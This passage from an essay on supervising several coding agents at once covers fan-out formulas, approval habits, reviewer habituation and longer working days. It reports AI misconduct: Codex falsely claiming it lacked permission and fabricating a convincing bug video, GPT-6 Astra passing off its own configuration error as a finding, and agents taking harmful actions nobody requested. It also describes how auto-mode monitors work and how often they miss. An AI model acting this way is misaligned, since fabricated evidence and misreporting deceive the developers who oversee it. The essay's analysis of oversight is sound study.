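G = [θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)
```

Here A is the factor by which output grows at the earlier stage, such as writing code, and G is the factor by which it grows at the next. θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. With an invented θ of 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by about 21%. Quadrupling the code raises that output by 25%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, so a developer in that position would gain almost nothing from a fifth agent.

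Developers can also speed up the work by spending less time on each review, as the last row of the table suggests. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, went further and argued for dropping routine human review, since one person with agents can now produce more code than ten people could read. Luu had seen this work at Centaur, a processor design company where about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests day and night. By Luu's account, fewer than one significant bug a year reached users. But Centaur employed roughly one test engineer for every designer, and Luu found that AI models write poor tests unless someone who understands testing directs them.

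Spotify did something similar for routine maintenance, merging most automated changes without the responsible team seeing them. It first had to strengthen its automated tests, because some teams had become careless about them when they could check every change by hand.

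## How many agents can one person supervise?

One person can probably supervise two to four coding agents doing ordinary work, though the upper end of that range comes from an experiment in which nobody had to review the code. The number depends on how long an agent can work usefully alone compared with how long a person needs to deal with it each time.

Engineers studied this question with robots and drones long before coding agents existed. In 2008, it still took several people to control one drone, and the US Defense Department hoped to have one person control several. To find out how many one operator could handle, researchers wrote a simple formula and tested it on people.

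### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure they named fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT), which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues defined in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on the robot to bring it back to its best performance.

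For a coding agent, neglect time is how long it can search, edit and test without needing anyone. Interaction time is how long the person takes, once the agent stops, to remember what the task was, read the question or the diff, decide, and type a reply.

Suppose a developer has just answered one agent. That agent will now work alone for NT minutes, and in that time the developer can deal with NT/IT other agents, one after another. Counting the first agent as well gives the formula:

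```
FO = NT/IT + 1
```

Suppose each agent works alone for 22 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. The fan-out is 22/2 + 1, or 12 agents. The developer deals with the first agent from 10:00 to 10:02, the second from 10:02 to 10:04, and so on, finishing with the twelfth at 10:24. By then the first agent has worked alone for 22 minutes and needs attention again.

Two minutes is a short time to read a diff. If careful review raises the interaction time to five minutes, the fan-out falls to 22/5 + 1, or 5.4, so a sixth agent would spend part of its time waiting.

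The formula also assumes that the person responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that real operators cannot do this. A drone may have to wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They added both delays to the formula as wait time (WT):

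```
FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1
```

If each agent in the careful-review example waits three minutes for attention, the fan-out becomes 22/(5 + 3) + 1, or 3.75.

This correction counts a minute of waiting as a minute of the person's work. That is reasonable when the person hasn't noticed that the agent is waiting, because the minute is wasted. It is less reasonable when agents queue, because the person is busy with another agent in the meantime. Cummings and Mitchell meant the result only as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control.

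Even an upper limit can be too high, because it leaves no time for anything else. The developer with 12 agents works without a pause from 10:00 onwards. Cummings and Mitchell cited studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the limit of 12 agents falls to about eight, and the limit of 5.4 falls to 3.8.

### People in charge of robots

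In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. At first they paid students individually, but some just put in the time and collected the money, so they switched to races with cash prizes, in which eight people at a time competed to touch ten hidden targets. Each person had 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number that were moving.

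The robots were of three kinds, all with the same controls:

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out with dense obstacles | Fan-out with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries to continue | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Looks ahead and plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 |

People could keep more robots going when each one needed less help, as the formula predicts. When a smaller display meant participants had to scroll to see the whole maze, the fan-out for the planning robots in the dense maze fell from 5.11 to 3.97, even though the robots were no worse.

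Olsen and Wood also found that neglect time is hard to measure in advance. They put a robot at a random place in the maze and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. This consistently gave too high a figure, because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end and gave it short, easy goals when they didn't trust it.

Crandall and colleagues used measurements from individual robots to predict how well a team of them would do. To measure neglect and interaction times, they had 13 people guide robots through mazes while doing other tasks. Another 24 people then managed three robots at once. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex ones, people whose robots needed frequent directions finished sooner than the model predicted. They had too much to do, so they parked the robots in different areas and ignored each one until a target appeared nearby.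 The model didn't account for this strategy because it assumed that no robot could do another's job.

Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came closer to the pressure of real work. Twelve people, nine of them military officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones that had to reach targets on time. They did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. On average, an operator took about 82 seconds to deal with a drone that needed help. A drone in a queue waited 35 seconds, but one whose problem the operator hadn't noticed waited 264 seconds.

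Adding these waits to the formula cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The cut was smallest with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so the experiment is weak evidence about which version was best. But unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in both sessions, 63% in the easier one and 72% in the harder one.

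One version of the software was meant to save its users' attention by highlighting busy periods ahead and suggesting changes to the schedule. Instead, they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula treats interaction time as fixed, but interaction time tends to grow with the number of agents. Someone who returns to a task has to remember what it was for and what has happened since. Thorsten Ball, a programmer who writes a newsletter, described a team that had to wait five minutes each time it rebuilt a virtual machine. People looked at something else while they waited and forgot what they had been about to test. They started watching television on a second monitor because glancing at a familiar comedy distracted them less than changing windows.

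Olsen and Goodrich thought that having to regain the context of each robot was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Olsen and Wood later found some evidence that each robot takes more effort to handle when a person supervises more of them. When they made the bouncing robots run faster, people kept an average of 1.6 active instead of 4.4. The estimated effort per interaction fell by more than a quarter, probably because people had fewer robots to monitor and remember.

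A small increase of this kind has a large effect. In the earlier invented example, with 22 minutes of work and two minutes of attention, the fan-out falls from 12 to about 6.5 if each interaction takes 18 seconds longer for every agent in the rotation.

Developers have the same difficulty. Of the 16 people in the trial by Long and colleagues, 14 had already found switching between sessions mentally taxing, and 15 had struggled to reconstruct why an agent had made its decisions. Half of the 14 people in the earlier interviews kept written logs of what each session had decided and done. One said that after concentrating on one window, they "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" in another.

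Requests can also arrive while the developer is busy with another agent. The rotation in the first example avoids this only because every agent takes exactly 22 minutes. Suppose five agents each work for an average of 22 minutes and then need an average of five minutes of attention, with both times varying at random. Under a standard queueing calculation, which assumes exponentially distributed times, each request waits nearly six minutes on average before the developer gets to it. Only about 3.4 of the five agents are working at any moment on average, yet the developer has nothing to do for almost a quarter of the time.

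Mixed tasks make this worse. Crandall and colleagues' rule for teams of different robots is that the person must be able to attend to all the other robots within each robot's neglect time. Suppose one coding agent needs a quick answer every four minutes, and another has rewritten a payment system and its changes take 20 minutes to review. If the developer answers the first agent and then starts the review, the first agent works for four minutes and waits for 16.

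The formula gives a minute spent on the payment system the same weight as a minute spent on the wording of a login message, though a mistake in the payment system could do far more harm. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed tried to allow for this, commonly choosing one main task to watch closely and leaving the others to check later. Software can also recommend which agent needs attention next, but Olsen and Goodrich warned that using a poor measure of need may be worse than checking each one in turn. A robot with a broken wheel might always appear to need help most, even though the best decision would be to abandon it.

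The most serious omission is the quality of the supervision. A developer who cuts each review from five minutes to two raises the calculated fan-out from 5.4 to 12, even if the shorter reviews miss every bug. Crandall and colleagues defined neglect time by a performance threshold, so someone who accepts worse work can neglect the robots for longer. A claim that someone can supervise 12 agents means little unless it states the standard the work has to meet.

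### From drones to coding agents

A coding agent waiting for approval needs less urgent attention than a drone. An unattended drone may fly into danger, whereas the agent does nothing until someone answers, which wastes time but seldom breaks anything. An agent that has misunderstood its task is riskier to leave alone, because it keeps producing code that someone will have to read and throw away. It can also do real damage if it has access to a live database.

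Judging an agent's work can also take much longer than redirecting a robot. The operators in the drone experiment needed 82 seconds on average, while a change across forty files could take an hour to read properly. Long and colleagues quoted a blogger's estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, a person needs 3.5 to 10 minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute, so someone who read all the code could not keep up with even one agent writing continuously.

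Agents spend much of a turn searching files and running tests between stretches of writing. According to *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding agents' activity records, an agent takes about eight steps and makes 11 tool calls to handle one request, and a session contains more than nine requests on average. The developer therefore has to return to a typical session many times.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) examined how this changes the supervisor's job. They started from a well-known description of how people oversee machines such as autopilots, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. They watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each and asked them to draw what they did. The resulting framework has seven stages, including separate ones for waiting and reviewing. Unlike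 a drone operator, who judges a flight as it happens, a developer often has to judge finished work that nobody watched being made.

Rough estimates of fan-out in coding are low. Zed's median response times were 37 to 80 seconds. If an agent works for 80 seconds and then needs one minute of attention (an invented but modest figure), the fan-out is about 2.3, close to the one or two sessions that most developers run. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which drew on observations and a survey, found that experienced developers let agents work on only a few tasks at a time. The arithmetic suggests that they would gain little by adding more agents for short tasks, though they may have settled on that number out of habit or caution.

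The trial by Long and colleagues is the closest equivalent to the robot experiments for coding agents. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks, once with the researchers' tool for planning and monitoring and once without it. At their busiest, developers ran an average of 2.31 agents without the tool and 3.25 with it. They estimated that in future they could comfortably supervise an average of 2.56 agents without it and 4.00 with it. Most were fairly new to running agents in parallel, so practice might raise these figures.

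The tool mainly reduced unnoticed waiting, which had caused so much trouble with the drones. On a seven-point scale, developers' rating of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19. Their sense of control rose only from 3.94 to 4.31, and their rating of how well they had redirected the agents barely changed; neither difference was statistically significant.

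One reason may be that switching between sessions has some benefit. Two participants said that working out for themselves what each agent was doing helped them remember. They did this less often when the tool's summaries were available, and another participant described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Such a developer knows that an agent has stopped but may know less about what to tell it.

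The trial also left out the slowest part of the job, reviewing code and merging changes. The 3.25 is therefore the number of agents that people could keep moving for 20 minutes when they did not have to check the work. A better test would follow a method that Olsen and Goodrich described for robots, which is to add them one at a time until the team's performance stops improving. For coding, the same developers would work with one, two, four and eight agents and review every change, and researchers would count the bugs that got through.

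### Would better models raise the limit?

Better models should need less help, which ought to lengthen neglect time. The best-known measure of their progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. AXRP's *47* (2026), a January podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR has since reported that model capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

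A model's time horizon is not a neglect time, so it can't be used as one in the formula. If a model had a horizon of 27 hours and each job needed an hour of review, treating the horizon as neglect time would suggest that one person could supervise 28 agents. But the 27 hours is how long a skilled person would need, and the agent might finish the same job much sooner and need attention again. The model also fails half the time on jobs of that length. A failing agent may go wrong in the first five minutes and keep running without any sign of trouble, and its neglect time ends when it goes wrong, not when it stops.

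METR can also check the answers to its tasks, while a developer often has to decide whether the software does what its users wanted. Passing tests can speed up that decision, but the developer still has to make it.

Records of real use show no sign of agents working unattended for anything like a day. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers' conversations with coding agents from January to September 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. The median turn length stayed roughly stable over that period, as did the rates at which users interrupted agents or objected to their work. Developers may have given faster models harder tasks that took the same time, or kept tasks small so they could still review the results.

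Faster agents can lower the fan-out. In one of Olsen and Wood's races, tripling the speed of the simplest robots reduced fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, because the robots reached the next obstacle sooner. Similarly, if the coding agents in the careful-review example finished in 11 minutes instead of 22, the fan-out would drop from 5.4 to 3.2.

This would not reduce the developer's output, because the pace of review limits it either way. Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep busy, not how much useful work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich noted that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but usually serves no purpose.

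A better model helps most when it lets the developer approve more good work per minute of attention. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first system needed people to review 29.6% of its work, while the second needed them to review 39.2%, about a third more. The first system may have been better at identifying when it was likely to be wrong.

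Developers have found ways to reduce the attention each task needs without waiting for a better model. In online discussions, Park and colleagues found people putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the checking, and writing down instructions they would otherwise repeat. Planning also takes attention, though. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that could work alone for a long time if someone first described its world and its goal in formal logic. Writing that description could take so much effort that the operator would have less free time than before.

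## Does checking get worse as sessions multiply?

Checking probably gets worse as people add sessions, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how well people spot a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones, and how reviewers change over months of reading agents' code. None of these studies compared the same people supervising one session and several.

A developer can approve an action before it happens, redirect an agent while it works, or review the result at the end. Each check catches mistakes that the others miss. Suppose that during the login repair, the agent requests permission to run a command that empties the table of user accounts, so that its tests can start with a clean database. If the laptop is connected to the live website, the command would delete every customer's account. A developer who reads the request can refuse it. Reading the diff afterwards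 would be too late, and the diff would not show the deletion because it lists only changes to the code.

Now suppose the agent misreads the request and starts rewriting the whole login page. Each edit is harmless on its own, so approval requests give little warning. A developer who is watching can still stop the agent early. Or suppose the agent's code shows "You are logged in" even to people who typed the wrong password. Someone has to read the diff or try the page to notice that.

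Extra sessions probably harm redirection first, because approval requests and diffs wait for the developer, while a misguided agent carries on.

### What users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the broadest picture of users' habits, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that customers use through Anthropic's API. According to Blockchain News (2026), new Claude Code users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

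Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as giving up step-by-step approval but intervening when something seems unusual. This would make sense, since watching for trouble takes less effort than answering every request. But the figures also fit more mundane explanations. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so Anthropic cautioned that part of the shift may come from users learning to change the setting. Users who turn approvals off also can no longer redirect the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions could therefore become more common without anyone paying closer attention.

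The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Some of these people probably ran sessions in parallel, but Anthropic analysed their behaviour by experience, not by how many sessions they had open. The interruption rate also leaves out turns that needed an interruption and didn't get one.

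### What a 97% approval rate can mean

People nearly always say yes to the approval requests they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%, and an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

The approval rate alone cannot show how carefully someone checks requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of requests and stop every dangerous one. Someone who approved every request without reading it would have a rate of 100%, only a tenth of a percentage point higher.

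Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, according to Anthropic, so they don't approve everything they're shown. But a plan gives a developer much more to disagree with than a request to run the tests does. The 97% also leaves out requests that never appear because permission checks are switched off. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

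A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see how often people refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the organisers changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 89% of the same commands.

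Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

As a second check, the testers would have stopped only six commands beyond the 937 that auto mode stopped.

Most of these testers approved a harmful request, so harmless requests can't fully explain a high approval rate among them. Developers at work may do better, because the testers had no customers' data to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. The comparison also favours a product that Anthropic sells.

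The testers did worse as the number of requests increased. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The comparison is reliable only if the point at which each tester saw the command was random, and Anthropic did not specify whether it was.

If the decline is real, running sessions in parallel could bring it on sooner. Suppose each session produces ten requests an hour. A developer running one session would reach 50 requests in five hours, while a developer running twelve would get there in 25 minutes. But Anthropic's trial varied the number of earlier requests, not the number of sessions. Switching between projects could make people worse at checking requests, because they have to remember which agent is connected to which database, or better at it, if a change of subject keeps them alert.

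### Reviewing finished code

Reviewers of agents' code also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review at the start of people's experience to 0.79 at the end. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

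In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. The agents' later changes were also no smaller than their earlier ones, so they were probably not much quicker to read.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. Their evidence that inspection declined is that reviewers wrote fewer comments, but a reviewer who reads every line and finds fewer problems will also comment less and approve more often. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved.

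The researchers also did not count the defects that reviewers missed or record how many agents each person was running. Many reviewers may have been checking the work of agents that someone else had started. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the researchers attribute mainly to a longer queue. The queue could have grown because people started more agents, or because the timing of the agents' submissions changed.

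Researchers could settle the question by planting known bugs in agents' changes, much as Anthropic planted commands, and comparing how many the same developers miss with one session and with several.

### A convincing video of a bug

Luu's experience with Codex in mid-2025 shows how much a developer may have to notice. A user interface feature had stopped working, and Luu asked Codex to find which change between two dates had broken it. Codex first named a change made after the later date, which could not be right. It then gave one or two more wrong answers before giving a plausible one. When Luu asked for proof, Codex said it had written a test that confirmed the answer.

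Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment, with the whole system running. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission and made a video in an automated browser instead. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu found it convincing but felt that something was wrong, so tried both versions by hand. Codex had fabricated the bug by setting up an artificial browser environment that produced the failure.

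A person with eleven other sessions would have come back to a finished turn, a named change, a test said to confirm it and a video that agreed with the test, all from the same agent. Luu had just seen several wrong answers in a row, one of them impossible. Someone who had dealt with eleven other agents in the meantime might have forgotten those answers.

Each extra session also increases the time lost when a developer acts on a suspicion. In the earlier example of 12 agents that each need two minutes of attention, the developer has no time to spare. If the developer took 20 minutes instead of two to run both versions by hand, each of the other 11 agents would wait an extra 18 minutes, a total of more than three hours of agent time. A developer with one session would lose only the 20 minutes.

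Luu's account is a single case involving a model from 2025, but newer models still produce misleading evidence. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text the models could use too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. To catch the error, a reader would have to ask why the runs had failed, even though the finished report already attributed the failures to the models' abilities.

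### Letting machines do more of the checking

Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes checking as already shifting from the person towards evidence the agent can supply, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps that reproduce a bug. If people check badly and get worse with repetition, perhaps they should leave more of the checking to machines. But evidence is worth much less when the agent being checked produced all of it, as with the evidence Codex gave Luu.

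A mistake is less likely to pass tests that someone else wrote beforehand. A test that enters a wrong password and checks that it is refused would catch the faulty login message however many sessions the developer had open. But agents increasingly write the tests as well. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, described their usual standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review".

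Luu prefers randomised testing, in which a program generates huge numbers of varied inputs and looks for any that break the software. For the login page, these might include empty passwords, very long ones and names in unusual alphabets. Luu says that even a generator written by an AI model finds real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes, though it also misses basic cases. Luu also has independent agents try to reproduce a reported bug. One might study the code that produced a video while another watches the video. An agent that read the code behind the 2025 video might well have noticed the artificial environment. Luu reports that these repeated checks substantially reduce false reports, but gives no error rates.

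Restricted environments limit damage even when nobody is watching. For example, they can prevent an agent from emptying the live database by blocking its access. But each new task can need more configuration, as Anthropic points out, and giving the agent network access weakens the isolation. The restrictions also don't stop the agent from writing incorrect code, which will cause the same problems after release as it would have without them.

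Auto mode addresses the approval requests directly, and its advantage over tired people seems large. It is less reliable on mistakes from real work than the trial of testers suggests. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In one example, the user had asked Claude to clean up a pull request but had not mentioned a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of changes. Auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the agent can usually find another way to proceed after a block.

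Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It reported that agents took a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Auto mode leaves people to check the quality of the code. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check by the second model, because someone can inspect those changes later. The second model would therefore not catch the faulty login message. A developer who turns on auto mode and starts more sessions has fewer requests to answer but more code to review, and Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose and comments fell in review.

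The developer could review results in batches at set times, which would at least reduce switching. Waiting may not lower a reviewer's standards, since Yu and colleagues found almost no relation between how long a pull request waited and whether the reviewer approved it. But an agent that misunderstood its task would keep working until the next review. And if people tire of reviewing diffs, as Anthropic's testers seem to have tired of reviewing commands, they would check the last few in each batch least carefully.

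### When the reviewer is another model

The remaining possibility is to have a second model judge the work itself, but models may be poor judges of their own output. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. In the same tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that such favouritism persists after accounting for real differences in quality and extends to other models in the same family. *Self-attribution bias* reports that models often rate an action as less risky when they have just taken it.

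A model from another company therefore seems a better reviewer than a second copy of the agent. The bias probably matters less for narrow questions, such as whether a command will delete something important, than for judging whether code is good enough to release. In auto mode, the reviewer is another version of Claude, but Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that a persuasive one cannot sway its decision.

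Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee more checking, either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to $1,445 even if the program treats nobody else.

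With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. For two less capable models, the difference was only one to five points. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. In a statistical analysis across all five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents.

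Srinivasan and colleagues tried six kinds of review, either by other agents or by the manager. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it.

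The result has limits. All the models were versions of Claude, and another Claude model used the records to judge who had tested or fixed what. Because the two goals conflicted, a low score partly reflects a choice to save money. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was only three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. The missing checks also explained less of the gap in that task.

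A developer's separate sessions are also not a team in this sense, because each agent usually has its own task. The finding applies more closely to subagents that share one task, and to the idea that any extra reviewing agent will make up for a busy person. In separate sessions, only the developer is responsible for how the changes work together, unless the developer assigns that job to an agent and lets it test the combined result.

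People can sometimes stop checking a kind of work once they have measured how often it goes wrong. After its staff graded the models' work by hand, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Hong and colleagues wrote that the organisation now partly automates that step.

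## What does constant checking do to the working day?

Running agents seems to spread work into breaks, evenings and weekends, but the measured changes are modest, and nobody has isolated the effect of checking. Many developers who find supervision tiring also say agents have made their work lighter and more enjoyable.

### Why people keep looking

A developer who looks away may miss a mistake. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 agent users in August and September. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, a kind of mistake that a phone notification won't reveal.

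Idle agents can also feel more wasteful than they usually are. Naz Avo, who runs a software company, told LeadDev, for *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026), about skipping sleep because some of the day's usage allowance was left. In the earlier invented example, five agents each work for an average of 22 minutes and then need five minutes of attention. If all five are running when the developer leaves for a 45-minute lunch, four or five will probably have stopped by the end, with a combined idle time of about two hours. But the developer comes back to about 20 minutes of reviewing and can restart each agent along the way. The developer has lost only the reviewing they would have done in those 45 minutes.

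Many developers compare the work to a slot machine, because most prompts produce something ordinary and a few produce something wonderful. LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026) cites gambling research that found unpredictable rewards strongly motivate people to repeat a behavior. The comparison is plausible, but it relies on developers' own accounts. A proper test would vary how predictable an agent's results were and count how often people went back to it.

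A simpler explanation is that work with agents has fewer natural stopping points. Bhavin Sheth, another founder whom LeadDev interviewed, used to stop after getting stuck, but now one finished task leads to the next until the early hours. Some people also enjoy the work a great deal. In *Just One More Prompt*, a talk for a meeting called Claude Code Anonymous, steipete joked about being a "Claudoholic" and described texting friends who were also still up at 4 a.m. steipete also credited agents with bringing back a love of building things after about three years of burnout.

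### Eight months inside one company

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, watched these habits develop at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They published early findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. They observed people on site two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for the school, that the study also included more than 40 interviews, in which employees described how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day.

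Workers often prompted AI during lunch, in short gaps between tasks and just before leaving their desks, so that it could work while they were away, according to LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026). Engineers had a growing number of open tasks. Some ran several agents in parallel, and some revived long-postponed jobs that an agent could now do in the background. Colleagues outside engineering added to the engineers' work, because they had also started writing code with AI and asked engineers to coach them and review the results.

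Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* points out that the company had not required anyone to use AI, and some employees found their breaks less refreshing than before. Ye was most surprised that people described the same work in two ways. They spoke of momentum when they talked about prompting and experimenting, but some felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect when they looked back on their work as a whole.

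The study is good evidence of how work spreads, but not of how much it increases, because it covers one company, has no comparison group, and relies mainly on observation and interviews. It also covers all kinds of generative AI, from chatbots to coding agents. Ranganathan and Ye describe the research as still in progress.

### Longer hours, by the clock

The most detailed measurements come from a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records of when developers there saved changes, opened pull requests and wrote reviews. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of this activity that fell well outside a developer's usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. The average developer went from 0.3 active weekend days a month to 0.6. After people adopted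 AI, the time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes.

He and colleagues warn that these figures overstate any change in hours. Someone who makes four changes a day instead of two leaves more timestamps, so one of them is more likely to fall late in the evening. But the records can also miss work, because a developer who reads an agent's message at dinner and approves a command leaves no trace in them. The doubling target may also have lengthened the day. Even so, extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise in pull requests, so most of the gain came from doing more each working day.

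Multitudes, a company that sells tools for tracking software teams, reported a similar pattern among more than 500 developers. According to Scientific American, they merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside normal hours. If all commits had risen as fast as pull requests, the share made out of hours would have fallen slightly. Lauren Peate, the founder of Multitudes, thinks employers' expectations contributed to the extra hours, because the developers her company interviewed spoke of pressure to get more done. But Eren Celebi, an engineer at the advertising firm WPP, told LeadDev that nobody had asked for the late-night coding and that it was hard to get up from the computer.

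LeadDev also cites an analysis by ActivTrak, a workplace monitoring company, of 163,638 employees in many kinds of job from 2023 to 2025. It attributes rises of 46% in productive hours on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays to AI. These increases could amount to only a few minutes per person, since most people do little work at weekends. In LeadDev's own 2026 survey, 45% of respondents said they worked more hours than a year earlier, up from 38% in the 2025 survey. Neither figure shows that AI was the cause.

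Studies of other kinds of AI have found that it saves time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a representative survey of Korean workers, estimated that generative AI reduced working time by 3.8%. Workers took most of the saved time as leisure on the job and did not produce more. In a randomised trial at 66 large firms, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found that regular users of Microsoft's Copilot spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email. These results may not apply to coding agents, because an agent may still be working and need checking when its owner goes home, whereas an assistant finishes drafting an email in seconds.

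*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in time diaries from 2004 to 2023: people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. The disagreement continued into late 2026. *'The goal can’t simply be AI usage'* (Moore, 2026) covered a report that people using AI worked up to 90 minutes extra a day. A month later, *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported that most ordinary workers did not share their bosses' view that AI had shortened the working day.

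### Less work, but more tiring

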